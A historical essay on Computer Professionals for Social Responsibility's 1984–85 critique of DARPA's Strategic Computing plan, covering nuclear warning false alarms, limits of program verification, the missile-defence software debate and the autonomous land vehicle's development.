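# The 1984–85 critique of DARPA's Strategic Computing plan by Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility

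## DARPA's 1983 plan and the computer scientists who opposed it

On 28 October 1983 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds long-range research for the US Department of Defense, issued *Strategic Computing*, a plan for a new generation of intelligent computers. The plan promised a robot reconnaissance vehicle for the Army, an electronic assistant for Air Force pilots and a system to help Navy commanders run a battle. It began a research programme of the same name that ran until 1993.

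Severo Ornstein, Brian Cantwell Smith and Lucy Suchman, members of a young American group called Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR), answered DARPA's plan in a short article that appeared in several versions in 1984 and 1985. They objected to automating critical military decisions. They wrote that in some military situations there may be no way to reach reliable decisions, with computers or with people. This claim is narrower than the one many people remember them making, that DARPA could not build the technology.

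### Why DARPA wanted the programme

Computing received about 10 percent of DARPA's budget, according to *Strategic Computing at DARPA*, a July 1985 article in *Communications of the ACM*. Most of the rest went to ordnance and aerospace. For computer scientists, that was still a very large sum. Military funding dominated their field in the United States, according to *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism*, Finn and DuPont's 2020 history of CPSR's first decade. From 1962 DARPA had a separate computing office, which supported interactive computing, graphics, artificial intelligence (AI) and the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet.

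Strategic Computing cost an extra $1 billion by 1993, more than DARPA's computing office had spent in its first twenty years (Roland and Shiman 2002). Roland and Shiman's book, *Strategic Computing*, is the main history of the programme. DARPA commissioned it, then withdrew the funding before they had finished.

Two men with different aims shaped the plan. Robert Kahn, who ran the computing office, wanted better chips, faster machines and progress in AI, and trusted that uses would follow. Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, had to sell the idea to generals and members of Congress, so he wanted products they could picture. He tied Kahn's programme to President Reagan's arms build-up and to American anxiety about Japan.

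The anxiety was about Japan, which in 1981 had announced its Fifth Generation project, a national effort to build computers for AI. Edward Feigenbaum, an AI researcha whom DARPA had long funded, and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned in a 1983 book that Japan was about to dominate the field. Congress was alarmed, and in April 1983 a senior staff member of the House Armed Services Committee told Cooper that DARPA looked indifferent to the threat and should spend well over the $50 million it was requesting for the first year.

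Cooper and Kahn had come home from Japan thinking the Japanese were far behind and on the wrong path. Cooper still used Japanese competition to argue for the programme, "unabashedly", as he later told Roland and Shiman. The main text of the plan does not name Japan. Japanese competition therefore explains how the programme got its money better than it explains why DARPA wanted the programme.

In the plan, DARPA argued that faster weapons had sped up battles, making armed forces rely more on computers. But battles had also become less predictable, and existing computers coped badly with anything their programmers had not foreseen. DARPA gave the example of a radar used in a recent war. Enemy aircraft approached in groups of four and split in four directions as they came over the horizon. The radar aimed at the middle of the spreading group, jittered, and lost all four. The fix was logically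 simple, but troops in the field had no way to program it into the machine. Programmers at home had to recreate the problem, write new software and have it flown out, which took several days even as a crash effort.

### What the plan proposed

DARPA drew the programme as a stack. Shared facilities such as research computers, networks and chip-making services formed the bottom layer. Microelectronics came next, followed by new computer designs, chiefly machines with many processors working in parallel. The AI functions (vision, speech, natural language and expert systems) were above those, and the three military applications were at the top.

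The applications were also meant to create what DARPA called "pull", by setting requirements for the technologies they depended on. A pilot who talks to his aircraft, for example, needs speech recognition that works in cockpit noise of up to 115 decibels. DARPA estimated that a first demonstration would take about 40 million instructions per second, from hardware small enough to fit in a fighter. That requirement gave the designers of computers and chips a target.

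One application went to each service:

- The Army's was an autonomous land vehicle. In DARPA's example it would cross up to 50 kilometres of country on its own, identify targets and report back.
- The Air Force's was the Pilot's Associate, which would take over routine chores in the cockpit, warn of developing faults and offer tactical knowledge.
- The Navy's was a battle management system for an aircraft carrier and its escorts. It would assemble a picture of the battle, guess at enemy intentions, and propose and compare courses of action for the commander.

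DARPA presented these as examples that it might later replace. It also wrote of going beyond them to completely autonomous land, sea and air vehicles that could carry out attack missions.

DARPA estimated that the first five years would cost about $600 million, but gave yearly figures only for the first three: $50 million, $95 million and $150 million. Of that $295 million, $159 million was for the technology base (chips, computers and AI functions), $79 million for shared facilities and $48 million, or 16 per cent, for applications. DARPA expected the applications' share to climb later in the decade. Reagan signed the appropriation on 8 December 1983, six weeks after the date on the plan.

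All three applications relied on expert systems, which DARPA singled out as perhaps the most stunning of the recent advances. An expert system is a program that applies a large set of if-then rules taken from human experts. Two invented rules for the radar show how it works:

- Rule 1: IF one radar target divides into several that move apart, THEN they are separate aircraft.
- Rule 2: IF the targets are separate aircraft AND one of them is heading for the base, THEN track that one.

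The program holds a list of facts and compares it with the IF part of each rule. When a target divides, Rule 1 applies, or "fires", and the program adds to the list the fact that these are separate aircraft. That fact meets the first condition of Rule 2. If one aircraft is also heading for the base, Rule 2 fires too, and the radar follows that aircraft. A real system chains together hundreds or thousands of such steps. According to DARPA, systems at the time averaged about 2,000 rules and fired 50 to 100 a second. The plan aimed for 30,000 rules and 12,000 firings a second.

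Expert systems attracted soldiers for two reasons. The program can list the rules it used, so a commander can ask why it gave the advice it did. A specialist can also add a rule without rewriting the rest, which is why DARPA offered expert systems as an answer to the radar problem. They would have shortened the repair but not predicted the trick, because somebody still has to think of Rule 1. DARPA conceded that getting such knowledge out of experts and into usable form was the slowest part of the work, but it was confident that methods for mechanising expert knowledge, and even common sense, had "solidified". The three critics flatly disagreed about common sense.

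### CPSR and the three authors

CPSR began in October 1981, when computer scientists at Stanford University and Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) started a discussion group on PARC's message system, according to Stanford University Libraries' *Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, Records, 1980-2007*. They discussed nuclear war and how computers might help start one. They chose the name in the summer of 1982 and incorporated in March 1983, two weeks before Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, the missile defence programme that the press called "Star Wars".

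CPSR was already worried about nuclear accidents when it encountered DARPA's 1983 Strategic Computing plan, and it interpreted the plan with that concern in mind. The Public Sphere Project's notice of CPSR's end, *CPSR Dissolution and Gary Chapman, Winner of CPSR's Norbert Wiener Award*, simplifies this history by giving opposition to Strategic Computing as the purpose of CPSR's launch in 1981, two years before the plan.

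PARC was a natural home for such a group because computer scientists who worked there could avoid applying for DARPA money. The members modeled the group on Physicians for Social Responsibility, whose members took a moral position and argued for it from their professional expertise. Finn and DuPont record that CPSR peaked in 1988–89, with 3,100 paying members in 21 chapters. It was still growing when the critique appeared.

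Ornstein, a computer engineer and co-founder of CPSR, had started out on SAGE, the computerised air defence system of the 1950s, and later helped build the ARPANET's first switching computers under a DARPA contract. Smith, a computer scientist with a strong interest in philosophy, was CPSR's first president. Suchman was an anthropologist who studied how people use machines at work, and she co-directed the Palo Alto chapter.

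The group argued about what kind of objection to make. Suchman often led discussions of whether to oppose military computing because it was wrong or because it would not work. Smith wanted CPSR to keep to technical arguments, above all about the limits of computers. The article Suchman and Smith wrote with Ornstein combines a technical premise with a conclusion about what nobody should do, which partly explains why readers have understood its claim differently.

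### What they published, and what they did not dispute

The critique first reached a wide public as "Strategic Computing" in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in December 1984. *Communications of the ACM*, the journal of the main American computing society, printed a version in February 1985. The magazine *Computers and People* reprinted that version in its May–June 1985 issue as "The 'Strategic Computing Plan': An Assessment". It runs to under four pages and quotes a newspaper story of 26 April 1984, so its authors must have finished it after that date, at least six months after the plan came out.

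The wording differs slightly between versions. The *Bulletin* text, in the sentences Finn and DuPont quote, warns that AI systems, like all others, may act inappropriately in situations nobody anticipated. It therefore argues "against using them for decision-making in situations of potentially devastating consequence". The central statement in the *Communications* text also covers people. It criticizes the plan's hope for reliable decisions where there "may simply be no way" to get them, by computer or by human judgment.

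The article was less than a year old when *Computers and People* reprinted it with a heading and summary that turned that "may" into a flat denial. The heading over the passage has the word "impossible", and the summary on the contents page describes situations in which neither humans nor machines "can actually be reliable".

DARPA imagined using the plan's results to rely more and more on automatic decisions in critical military situations, which the computer scientists thought extremely dangerous. They wrote that their concern was not with the technology base or with military projects as such, and they did not question the power of AI as a new and important technology. This was a large concession, because the technology base alone took 54 per cent of the money DARPA budgeted for the first three years.

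Later summaries tend to merge CPSR's criticism of Strategic Computing with its criticism of the Strategic Defense Initiative. Finn and DuPont write that, in CPSR's expert opinion, both programmes were likely to contain software errors and so "should not be developed". That fits the missile defence programme well. CPSR told the public that nobody could write trustworthy software of that complexity, and it circulated the reports of David Parnas, a computer scientist who resigned from an advisory panel on missile defence in 1985 because he thought its goals unattainable. But the two programmes were separate. Roland and Shiman describe how many people thought one was a front for the other, because they had similar names, began in the same year and both involved DARPA. People could therefore easily apply an argument about missile defence software to Strategic Computing's robot vehicle.

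The three authors still doubted that expert systems could acquire common sense, and they thought AI researchers tended to promise too much. But the two claims depend on different evidence. A working robot vehicle would refute the claim that DARPA could not build one, but it would not show whether a machine, or a general, can decide reliably in the first minutes of a nuclear crisis.

### Research on a military timetable

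The critics also objected that the plan aimed to focus computer scientists on military objectives instead of letting them follow their own course. They wrote that it would do this by tying research money to military needs, setting strict timetables, and choosing applications that would "pull" the science along.

The description was accurate. DARPA itself used the word "pull" and set goals by fiscal year. Speech systems were to recognise 100 words from a known speaker in severe noise by 1986, and sentences from any speaker, using a 10,000-word vocabulary, by 1992. Others had noticed the same thing earlier. In March 1984 the historian Emma Rothschild asked in the *New York Review of Books* whether it mattered that the programme was transforming academic computer science while Japan's equivalent would be civilian. Newman (1984), in *Strategic Computing in the New York Review of Books*, passed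 her questions on to an online forum for AI researchers.

DARPA planned to draw most of the staff from industry to avoid "a dangerous depletion of the university computer science community". The money came on top of the existing computing budget, so nobody had to lose a grant to pay for the programme, and Roland and Shiman find that most computer scientists welcomed it. This answers the fear that the programme would strip the universities of people or funds, but not the complaint about the direction of research, because new money with military goals attached can change what a field works on without taking staff or funds away.

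Ornstein, Smith and Suchman gave the timetables one paragraph and then turned to automatic decisions, so they never showed what harm the timetables would do. Kahn's views could have supported their case. He thought it unrealistic to specify in advance the exact product of a line of research, and he had resisted building the programme around applications. Cooper overruled him because he did not think he could get the money without applications.

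## Nuclear warning and missile defence: the argument against automatic decisions

Ornstein, Smith and Suchman built their case on the danger of nuclear war. The United States and the Soviet Union could by then destroy each other in less than an hour, and the three authors thought that automatic decisions would make this situation worse. Their argument, in the text that Computers and People reprinted, has six steps:

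1. Weapons have become more powerful, so a mistake can do more damage.
2. People plan operations far from the time and place where forces carry them out. Armed forces therefore depend on large, complex systems of command and communication.
3. War moves faster, so a miscalculation can spread before anyone can stop it.
4. Faster battles push armed forces to use more computers. Existing computers fail when something unexpected happens, and people cannot keep up without computers. DARPA concludes that the forces need better computers.
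5. DARPA gives no reason to think that the better computers would be reliable in these situations. Any computer system, with or without AI, can respond properly only to a limited range of situations.
6. Relying on automatic decisions would therefore give policymakers and the public a false sense of security, and make a crisis more dangerous.

The argument has a gap between its last two steps. Even if DARPA had not shown that its computers would be reliable, they might still have made better decisions than a frightened officer. CPSR answered by pointing to the record of the American missile warning system, which had regularly raised false alarms. People with "judgement and common sense" had caught them because, so far, they had always had enough time.

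### The false alarms

The article mentions a moonrise, a flock of geese, a training tape and a failing chip, all in one sentence and without dates.

On 5 October 1960, an early-warning radar at Thule, Greenland, reported a large number of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. *The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) describes how officers discussed the report and decided that an attack was very unlikely, because international tension was not especially high, the system had only just gone into service, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. The radar had picked up its own signals bouncing off the rising moon, which its designers had not thought of.

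On 9 November 1979 a technician put a training tape that simulated a large Soviet attack into a live computer at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command. Ten fighters took off from three bases, and about six minutes passed before officials decided there was no attack, according to Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip*. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* explains that staff had checked with the radar sites, which had detected no missiles.

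The best account of the chip is *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), by two senators whom the chairman of the Armed Services Committee had asked to investigate. At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the nuclear bombers, showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. Officers called NORAD, where nobody saw any missiles, but the bomber crews started their engines as a precaution. The display cleared and then showed land-based missiles. After that, a display at the Pentagon showed missiles from submarines.

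To check that its lines were working, NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a message in the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip was randomly replacing some of those zeros with 2s. Officers at all the command posts decided within minutes that the data were wrong, because the satellites and radars had detected nothing, the numbers did not change as they would in an attack, and different command posts were seeing different numbers. Three days later NORAD ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault. The error recurred, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

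### What human review was doing

When data looked threatening or ambiguous, officers at four command posts held a conference. The first stage was a "missile display conference", in which duty officers took part and which ended when the NORAD commander judged whether the data showed a threat. If he thought a threat was possible, a "threat assessment conference" brought in more senior people, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The president would join only at the last stage, a "missile attack conference". Hart and Goldwater counted the conferences over eighteen months:

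| Type of conference | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 |

The 147 conferences about possible threats, or about two a week, are a better measure of false alarms of an attack than the 3,703 routine conferences. Satellites look for the heat of a rocket motor, and other things in the atmosphere or on the ground can look similar. Some routine conferences followed changes to the sensors. Officers held only four threat assessment conferences and had never held a missile attack conference. People were therefore constantly screening out doubtful warnings, mostly at the first stage.

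Only two of the four threat assessment conferences, those about the tape and the chip, came from false data inside the computer system. On 3 October 1979 a radar mistook a falling rocket body for a launch. William Odom, a colonel on the White House staff, took the call at four in the morning. He found it "chilling" and wondered how to use the four or five minutes that remained, according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). On 15 March 1980 Soviet forces launched four missiles in training, and the projected track of one included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon, according to Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*.

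These numbers probably leave out some computer faults. NORAD kept no record of them before June 1980, and its spokesmen guessed that they happened two or three times a year. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* describes a memo by Defense Secretary Harold Brown that mentions a third false alert in May or June 1980, which the public had not known about.

The record supports the three critics, but some cases support them much more strongly than others. Checking NORAD's figures against the satellites and radars is mechanical, so a computer can do it. After June 1980 NORAD automated some checking by adding programs that traced each message to make sure that what went out matched what had come in. It also changed the test message so that it no longer looked like an attack. The moonrise is better evidence for keeping people involved, because a programmer in 1960 would have been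 very unlikely to write a rule about where Khrushchev was.

People also caused some of the trouble, as when someone loaded the training tape. Hart and Goldwater noted "an air of confusion" on 3 June after officers had decided that the data were wrong, and asked whether the same officers could have handled a real attack that began with stray data. The senators still concluded that the country had in no way been close to nuclear war, because people had correctly judged the machines' errors. Brown told President Carter in a memo, which Time reported on when it was released, that there was "no chance" of anyone taking an irretrievable step on ambiguous computer data.

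Human review depended on having time. A land-based missile took about 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a submarine could take much less. If a weapon left only seconds, a person would not have time to telephone a radar site, and the good record of human review would no longer be a reason to trust it.

### What DARPA wrote about missile defence

The critics wrote that DARPA meant automatic systems to include "the control of strategic weapons". They cited page 4 of the plan, where DARPA reported that commanders worried about what autonomous systems would do as peace turned into war, when the rules for using force may change quickly. DARPA called defence against nuclear missiles "an extremely stressing example". Such a defence would have to react so fast that it would probably depend almost completely on automated systems, in very complex and unpredictable conditions.

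This prediction concerns missile defence. DARPA did not propose on that page that a computer should launch nuclear weapons, and missile defence was not one of the programme's three applications. A reader who saw only the critics' phrase could easily think otherwise. But the critics were right that DARPA expected both near-total reliance on automation and very great unpredictability, without explaining there why anyone should trust the result.

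They also shortened a quotation from the same page, so that it reads that leaders facing unpredictable situations "will ... be forced to rely solely on their people". DARPA had written that leaders would continue to use computers for routine tasks but would "often be forced to rely solely on their people". Without the routine tasks and the word "often", DARPA seems to describe a complete failure of existing computers instead of a frequent one. The cut was careless, but it does not change the argument much, because the fourth step requires only that computers often fail in unpredictable situations.

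The critics exaggerated more seriously when they charged that DARPA promoted the view that machines could largely, "if not totally", replace people in critical decisions. DARPA did write of machines working with complete autonomy on some tasks, but it expected this to free people "to define objectives and to render judgments", and on page 4 it asked for "more capable machine assistance". The critics had good reason to doubt that people would keep that role once battles became fast enough, but they presented their own forecast as DARPA's policy.

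### The Senate hearing of April 1984

The critics' best evidence of what officials believed came from a Senate Foreign Relations Committee hearing, which they quoted from the *Los Angeles Times* of 26 April 1984. Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, testified with George Keyworth, Reagan's science adviser, and Lieutenant General James Abrahamson, who ran the Strategic Defense Initiative. They were discussing space lasers that would hit Soviet missiles during the boost phase, the first few minutes of flight, before the missiles released their warheads. The officials admitted that the White House might not have time to decide, and that a computer might have to decide instead.

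Senator Paul Tsongas suggested running R2-D2, the *Star Wars* robot, for president. He asked whether anyone had told the president that he was "out of the decision-making process", and Keyworth replied, "I certainly haven't." Senator Joseph Biden wanted to know whether an error might provoke the Soviets into launching a real attack, and asked the panel to suppose that the president made a mistake. Cooper interrupted: "We might have the technology so he couldn't make a mistake." Biden replied that Cooper had convinced him he did not want Cooper running the programme.

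Automatic defence could be destabilising even if no computer could launch a nuclear missile, as Biden's question shows. If the defence fired at an attack that was not happening, it could look to Moscow like the start of a war.

The critics thought Cooper's last remark showed that he believed computers could take over critical decisions and even correct human judgment. One irritable sentence is thin evidence for that conclusion. Roland and Shiman describe Cooper as privately opposed to the Strategic Defense Initiative, which he did not expect to succeed in his lifetime, and as trying at the hearing to be "a good soldier". By their account, he dismissed the senators' question as hypothetical and accused Biden of turning the hearing into a "carnival". The exchange was also about missile defence, which was a separate programme from the one the article was assessing. It is good evidence that officials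 were prepared to consider automatic firing, but weaker evidence of DARPA's intentions for Strategic Computing.

### Why a correct program can still fail

The Defense Department had spent many millions of dollars on "program verification", which uses mathematical proof to show that software is correct before anyone relies on it. Smith wrote *The Limits of Correctness* for a meeting of physicians against nuclear war in Budapest in the summer of 1985, to explain why such a proof would not be enough to solve the problem.

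Designers begin with a model, a simplified picture of the part of the world their program will deal with. They then write a specification, which states what the program should achieve in terms of the model, and the program, which gives the steps. A proof of correctness shows that any system that follows the program will satisfy the specification.

Smith used the example of a program whose specification is to take a number *C* and produce *A* and *B* such that *A* × *B* = *C*. Someone writes the program, proves it correct and types in 14, expecting 2 and 7. The program returns 1 and 14, which satisfies the specification because the designer forgot to rule out 1. The designer adds the conditions *A* ≠ 1 and *B* ≠ 1, and the next version returns −1 and −14, which also satisfies the specification. The proof was sound both times, but it showed only that two descriptions written by people were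 consistent with each other. Smith wanted computer scientists to call this "relative consistency" instead of "correctness".

Careful designers can fix the factoring program. Mismatches between the model and the world are harder to fix, because this type of proof doesn't check the model against the world. The model behind the Thule radar left out the moon. Even if someone had proved the software correct in 1960, the proof would have used the same model, and the system would still have mistaken the rising moon for a missile attack. Simulated battles have the same weakness, since designers build them from models too.

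Smith's argument about incomplete models applies most strongly to software that has to work the first time, and much less to automation in general. Every autopilot rests on an incomplete model, yet people fly with autopilots. Smith argued that people trust most software because it has worked for a long time where they use it, and because it could fail and be repaired along the way. Nobody could get that experience with a system for fighting a nuclear war.

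Smith applied the same reasoning to people, who also think with partial models. He wrote that a plan to let a computer decide within seconds to annihilate Europe should make us uneasy, and so should a plan to make a person decide that quickly. This is the clearest explanation of the 1984 article's doubts about both computers and human judgment. He suggested using treaty negotiations to slow the weapons down.

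Nancy Leveson, a specialist in software safety, made a similar point about proofs in a 2020 column. She wrote that formal verification can show only that two formal models are consistent with each other, and that virtually all accidents involving software come from unsafe requirements. egdaylight, a blogger on the history of computing, connects her column with Smith's paper.

### The argument over missile-defence software

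David Parnas resigned from the Strategic Defense Initiative's computing panel on 28 June 1985, the day the Budapest meeting began. His reasons, given in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985), were technical and did not include opposition to military work, which he had done for years. He argued that the software would have to distinguish warheads from decoys whose characteristics nobody could know before the battle, using a network that the enemy might already have damaged. Nobody could test the software under realistic conditions, and the war would be over before programmers could fix it. He did not expect AI to help, because programs built from experts' rules behaved in ways that were hard to predict, and there might be no human experts at telling warheads from decoys. Proofs would not help either without a specification that people could trust. Even if the system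 happened to work, he argued, nobody could be confident beforehand that it would.

Other members of the panel disagreed. Their report, the Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985* (1985), concluded that software technology could do the job within several years if designers chose a system that did not need tight coordination. If weapons and sensors worked fairly independently, one failure would do less harm, and engineers could judge the whole system by testing small parts. In an MIT debate that Bowyer summarises in *Video Review*, panel members Charles Seitz and Danny Cohen defended the project's feasibility against Parnas and the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum. Decentralisation works well against faults that occur separately but poorly against a mistake that all the parts share, such as a wrong assumption about decoys. Parnas had already pointed out that systems tolerate failures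 well only when the failures are independent. The two sides also had different standards for success. Parnas was judging Reagan's promise to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete", while the panel expected early versions only to stop enough warheads to make a Soviet attack uncertain. Even a defence that was allowed to miss some warheads could still fire at a false alarm, which was the concern of the 1984 article. As Jacky notes in *Against artificial intelligence in weapons*, the system was never built, so it was never tested in battle.

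### Replies to CPSR

DARPA seems never to have formally answered the article. Roland and Shiman mention no formal answer in their account of CPSR's criticism, and they write that CPSR's opposition made Strategic Computing more credible in the Pentagon. Jacky, a critic of the programme who wrote a chapter about it in 1987, recalls "blustering responses" from its advocates in the Defense Department. The official position closest to an answer came before the article. Schwartz, a trade-press reporter, wrote in 1984 that Pentagon officials had told Congress that men and computers would "operate as collaborators" in controlling complex weapons. That is a more modest goal than the one the critics attacked, but it leaves open who would decide if the two disagreed with only seconds left.

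John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, answered CPSR by name, though on missile defence. In a July 1985 draft, *Computing for SDI* (McCarthy, 1985), he objected that no law of computer science prevents people from verifying even the most complex programs. He may well have been right, but Smith's argument does not depend on such a law, since a fully verified program can still have the wrong model of the world.

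### Human control of nuclear launch

Governments later promised to keep humans in control of the decision that worried the critics most, whether to use nuclear weapons. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States committed to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. In November 2024, President Biden and China's Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

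Neither promise is a treaty, and a later government could drop either one. The American promise is broader because it also covers the information that reaches the president, which is where the tape and the chip caused errors. But neither promise gives the president more time. A president with five minutes to judge a warning would satisfy both promises but would still have to make the kind of hurried decision that Smith wanted treaties to prevent.

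## The autonomous land vehicle: common sense and the unexpected

The Army's robot vehicle gave DARPA a chance to show that a machine could cope with surprises in a setting less dangerous than a nuclear crisis. In its plan, DARPA imagined the vehicle crossing 50 kilometres of country at up to 60 km/h. It would plan a route from a digital map, correct the map using its sensors and steer by landmarks.

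DARPA worked out the computing requirements by scaling up from laboratory experiments:

| | Needed | Typical in 1983 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules in the navigation system | 6,500 | 2,000 | about 3 times |
| Rules fired per second | 7,000 | 50–100 | 70–140 times |
| Instructions per second for vision | 10–100 billion | 30–40 million | 250 to about 3,300 times |

All this had to fit into 15 cubic feet and run on less than a kilowatt. The number of rules needed by far the smallest increase. DARPA expected to need enormously faster machines, but only about three times as many rules as an average expert system already held. The three critics thought that writing down the knowledge as rules was the hard part.

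### Directions to a friend's house

To explain expert systems, DARPA gave the example of describing exactly how a person finds the way through a city with a map and landmarks, then turning the description into rules. Ornstein, Smith and Suchman never mentioned this example but used a very similar one. In the text that Computers and People reprinted, they wrote that when you direct a friend to your house, you do not have to give instructions about fallen trees, accidents or flat tyres, because your friend will deal with them.

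Writing rules for the friend is difficult for three reasons. The list of things that might happen is endless. Nobody knows beforehand which knowledge the journey will require. And people rarely notice that they are using such knowledge, so an expert cannot report it to the programmer interviewing him. The critics concluded that these difficulties undermine any attempt to codify common sense, and that the expert systems of the time had less of it than a small child.

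After the case of the radar that lost four aircraft, DARPA's answer to the unexpected was rules that soldiers could change quickly. The critics' reasoning suggests that there will always be another trick. Quick changes are very useful in a war that lasts for months, but useless in one that ends within an hour. DARPA also mentioned that the enemy had the same radar. A fallen tree is an accident, but an enemy with a copy of the machine can look for situations that will defeat it.

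These objections apply much more to hand-written rules than to programs that learn from examples. A learning program does not need an expert who can put their knowledge into words. Nor does anyone have to list obstacles such as fallen trees, if the program can generalise from the cases it has seen. DARPA included machine learning among its aims, but the critics did not discuss it.

The critique's broader claim, that every computer system can handle only a limited range of situations, applies even to learning programs, because they are limited by the examples they learn from. But the claim is so broad that it also applies to people, and it does not establish whether the range is wide enough for a particular job. For driving, somebody had to build the vehicle to find out.

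### What the vehicle could do

Martin Marietta, an aerospace company, won the contract in August 1984. It put a large fibreglass shell full of computers on an eight-wheeled chassis. The vehicle had a colour video camera to film the road and, from late 1985, a laser scanner to measure distances.

*Developing Technologies for Army Autonomous Land Vehicles* (Leighty and Lane, 1985) listed a goal for each year. In 1985 the vehicle was to drive 2 kilometres of paved road at up to 10 km/h. By 1990 it was to cross 20 kilometres of wooded country and drive 50 kilometres of roads at up to 50 km/h. The off-road goal for 1989 was only 10 km/h, a sixth of the top speed in DARPA's plan.

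The results below come from Roland and Shiman's history of the programme, the engineers' own account, and the National Academies' *Historical Perspective* on unmanned ground vehicles.

| Date | Course | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| May 1985 | 1 km of mostly straight paved road | about 3.5 km/h on average |
| November 1985 | Paved road with a sharp curve, turning back at a T-junction | up to 10 km/h |
| June 1986 | 4.5 km of paved road with an almost hairpin bend | up to 10 km/h |
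| October 1986 | Paved road with obstacles | up to 20 km/h where the road was clear |
| From August 1987 | Several kilometres of open country with gullies, scrub oak, rocks and steep slopes | 3.5–5 km/h |
| November 1987 | Road with plastic rubbish bins placed on it | 14 km/h on average, 20 km/h at most |

DARPA let the vehicle drive without its camera for up to a quarter of the first run. It steered by camera for 870 of the 1,016 metres and used stored data for the rest. The cross-country run of August 1987 was more impressive. For the first time, a vehicle drove itself across open country on a route it had chosen, using only a digital map and its sensors. In trials the following year, it completed about 75 percent of its runs.

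Martin Marietta kept fairly close to the schedule for the first three years. But the trials are weak evidence of how the vehicle would handle the unexpected. It could reliably detect only obstacles at least two or three feet high, so the engineers chose cross-country routes with no smaller obstacles. The National Academies wrote that there were "no surprises" that could endanger the vehicle.

### Why it lost the road

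Turk, Morgenthaler and colleagues (1987) explained in *Video Road-Following for the Autonomous Land Vehicle* how the vehicle found the road. A digital colour image records how bright each point is in red, *R*, and in blue, *B*. At the test site the paving was bluish and the dirt beside it reddish. The program calculated 0.5*R* − 0.5*B* for every point, which was low for paving and high for dirt. It then sampled the area where the previous image indicated the road would be, used the samples to set a threshold, and counted everything below the threshold as road. It traced the edges of the road and calculated where they lay on the ground. Each cycle took just over two seconds.

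The method relies on an assumption about colour that fails in ordinary conditions. Shadows, potholes and patches of new tarmac distorted the samples. The engineers solved some of these problems by using only the highest values in the sample, but that did not help with dirt on the road, which was the same colour as the shoulder. Heavy vehicles working around the robot kept bringing more dirt onto the paving. In autumn, the low sun glittered on polished pebbles in the road surface and caused more errors. Roland and Shiman write that the system behaved differently from month to month, and even from one test to the next.

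The shape of the road caused similar trouble. The University of Maryland's first program for calculating that shape did well in the laboratory, but outdoors it sometimes produced a shape in which the road folded back under itself. The next program assumed that the ground was flat, so it worked only on flat ground. A third could handle hills but not curves. A fourth solved that problem but ran too slowly on the vehicle's computers.

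This closely resembles the endless list the critics had described, since each repair worked only until the engineers met a condition they had not allowed for. But it does not directly confirm what the critics wrote about common sense, because they had asked how a machine would know what to do about a fallen tree, and this machine was having trouble seeing the road.

### Why DARPA cancelled it

DARPA ended the project in April 1988, and money and the lack of a customer mattered at least as much as the problems with vision. The first phase had cost over $13 million. Keeping the vehicle as a test bed would have cost another $3–4 million a year, and few researchers wanted to use it. The Army had no requirement for a robot combat vehicle. One officer complained that the vehicle was too easy a target because it was huge, slow and painted white, although DARPA had never meant it to go into battle.

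The project also provides evidence, which the 1984 article lacked, that military timetables could harm research. DARPA added a demonstration for May 1985, six months before the first one it had planned, and kept adding more. Martin Marietta's engineers could not risk a public failure, so they chose safe, existing technology and had little time to try researchers' new ideas. One contractor's obstacle-avoidance program worked on roads but not in a car park. In November 1987 Takeo Kanade, a vision researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, praised the engineers' efforts but called the project "too much demo-driven".

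Roland and Shiman conclude that the vehicle stifled the technology it was supposed to advance. The Good Science Project's history of the three applications argues that the vehicle may have done more for the underlying technology than the other two combined, because it made researchers test their ideas outdoors. Roland and Shiman have the stronger case about Martin Marietta's vehicle, where the demonstration timetables did harm. But much of the lasting progress came from a second vehicle, Navlab, which DARPA paid Carnegie Mellon to build under the same programme because the first was too busy with demonstrations.

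### Programs that learned to drive

Navlab was a van with room for computers and graduate students, and in its early tests it moved at ten centimetres a second. In 1988 one of the students, Dean Pomerleau, published a different way of steering it. His system, ALVINN, was a neural network, a program that adjusts a large number of internal connections until its outputs match the examples it is given. ALVINN learned to steer from examples of a person driving. It learned which features of the image mattered, so nobody had to program in the fact that paving is bluer than dirt. Strategic Computing had discounted neural networks, but ALVINN raised road speeds from about 20 km/h in 1988 to over 80 km/h in 1991.

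ALVINN avoided the problem that people cannot put all their knowledge into words, but it still had limits. In later trials, networks trained on paved roads also worked well on dirt roads, so they could generalise beyond their examples. But a network trained on a road with tall grass on either side had trouble after the grass had been cut and turned brown. Brown grass was missing from the training examples, just as a programmer might have left it off a list of rules.

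In 1995 a later Navlab vehicle steered itself for 98 percent of a trip across the United States to San Diego, using a system that combined learning with a model of the road. The conditions in which it failed included new asphalt in Kansas, at night and with no painted lines.

DARPA returned to open country in March 2004 with a prize race in the Mojave Desert. No vehicle finished the 240-kilometre course, and the best covered less than 12 kilometres. In October 2005 five vehicles completed a 212-kilometre course, four times the distance DARPA had imagined in 1983, although they did not have to find and identify targets. The third to finish took 7 hours and 14 minutes, an average of about 29 km/h. DARPA held a third race in a mock city in 2007. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities.

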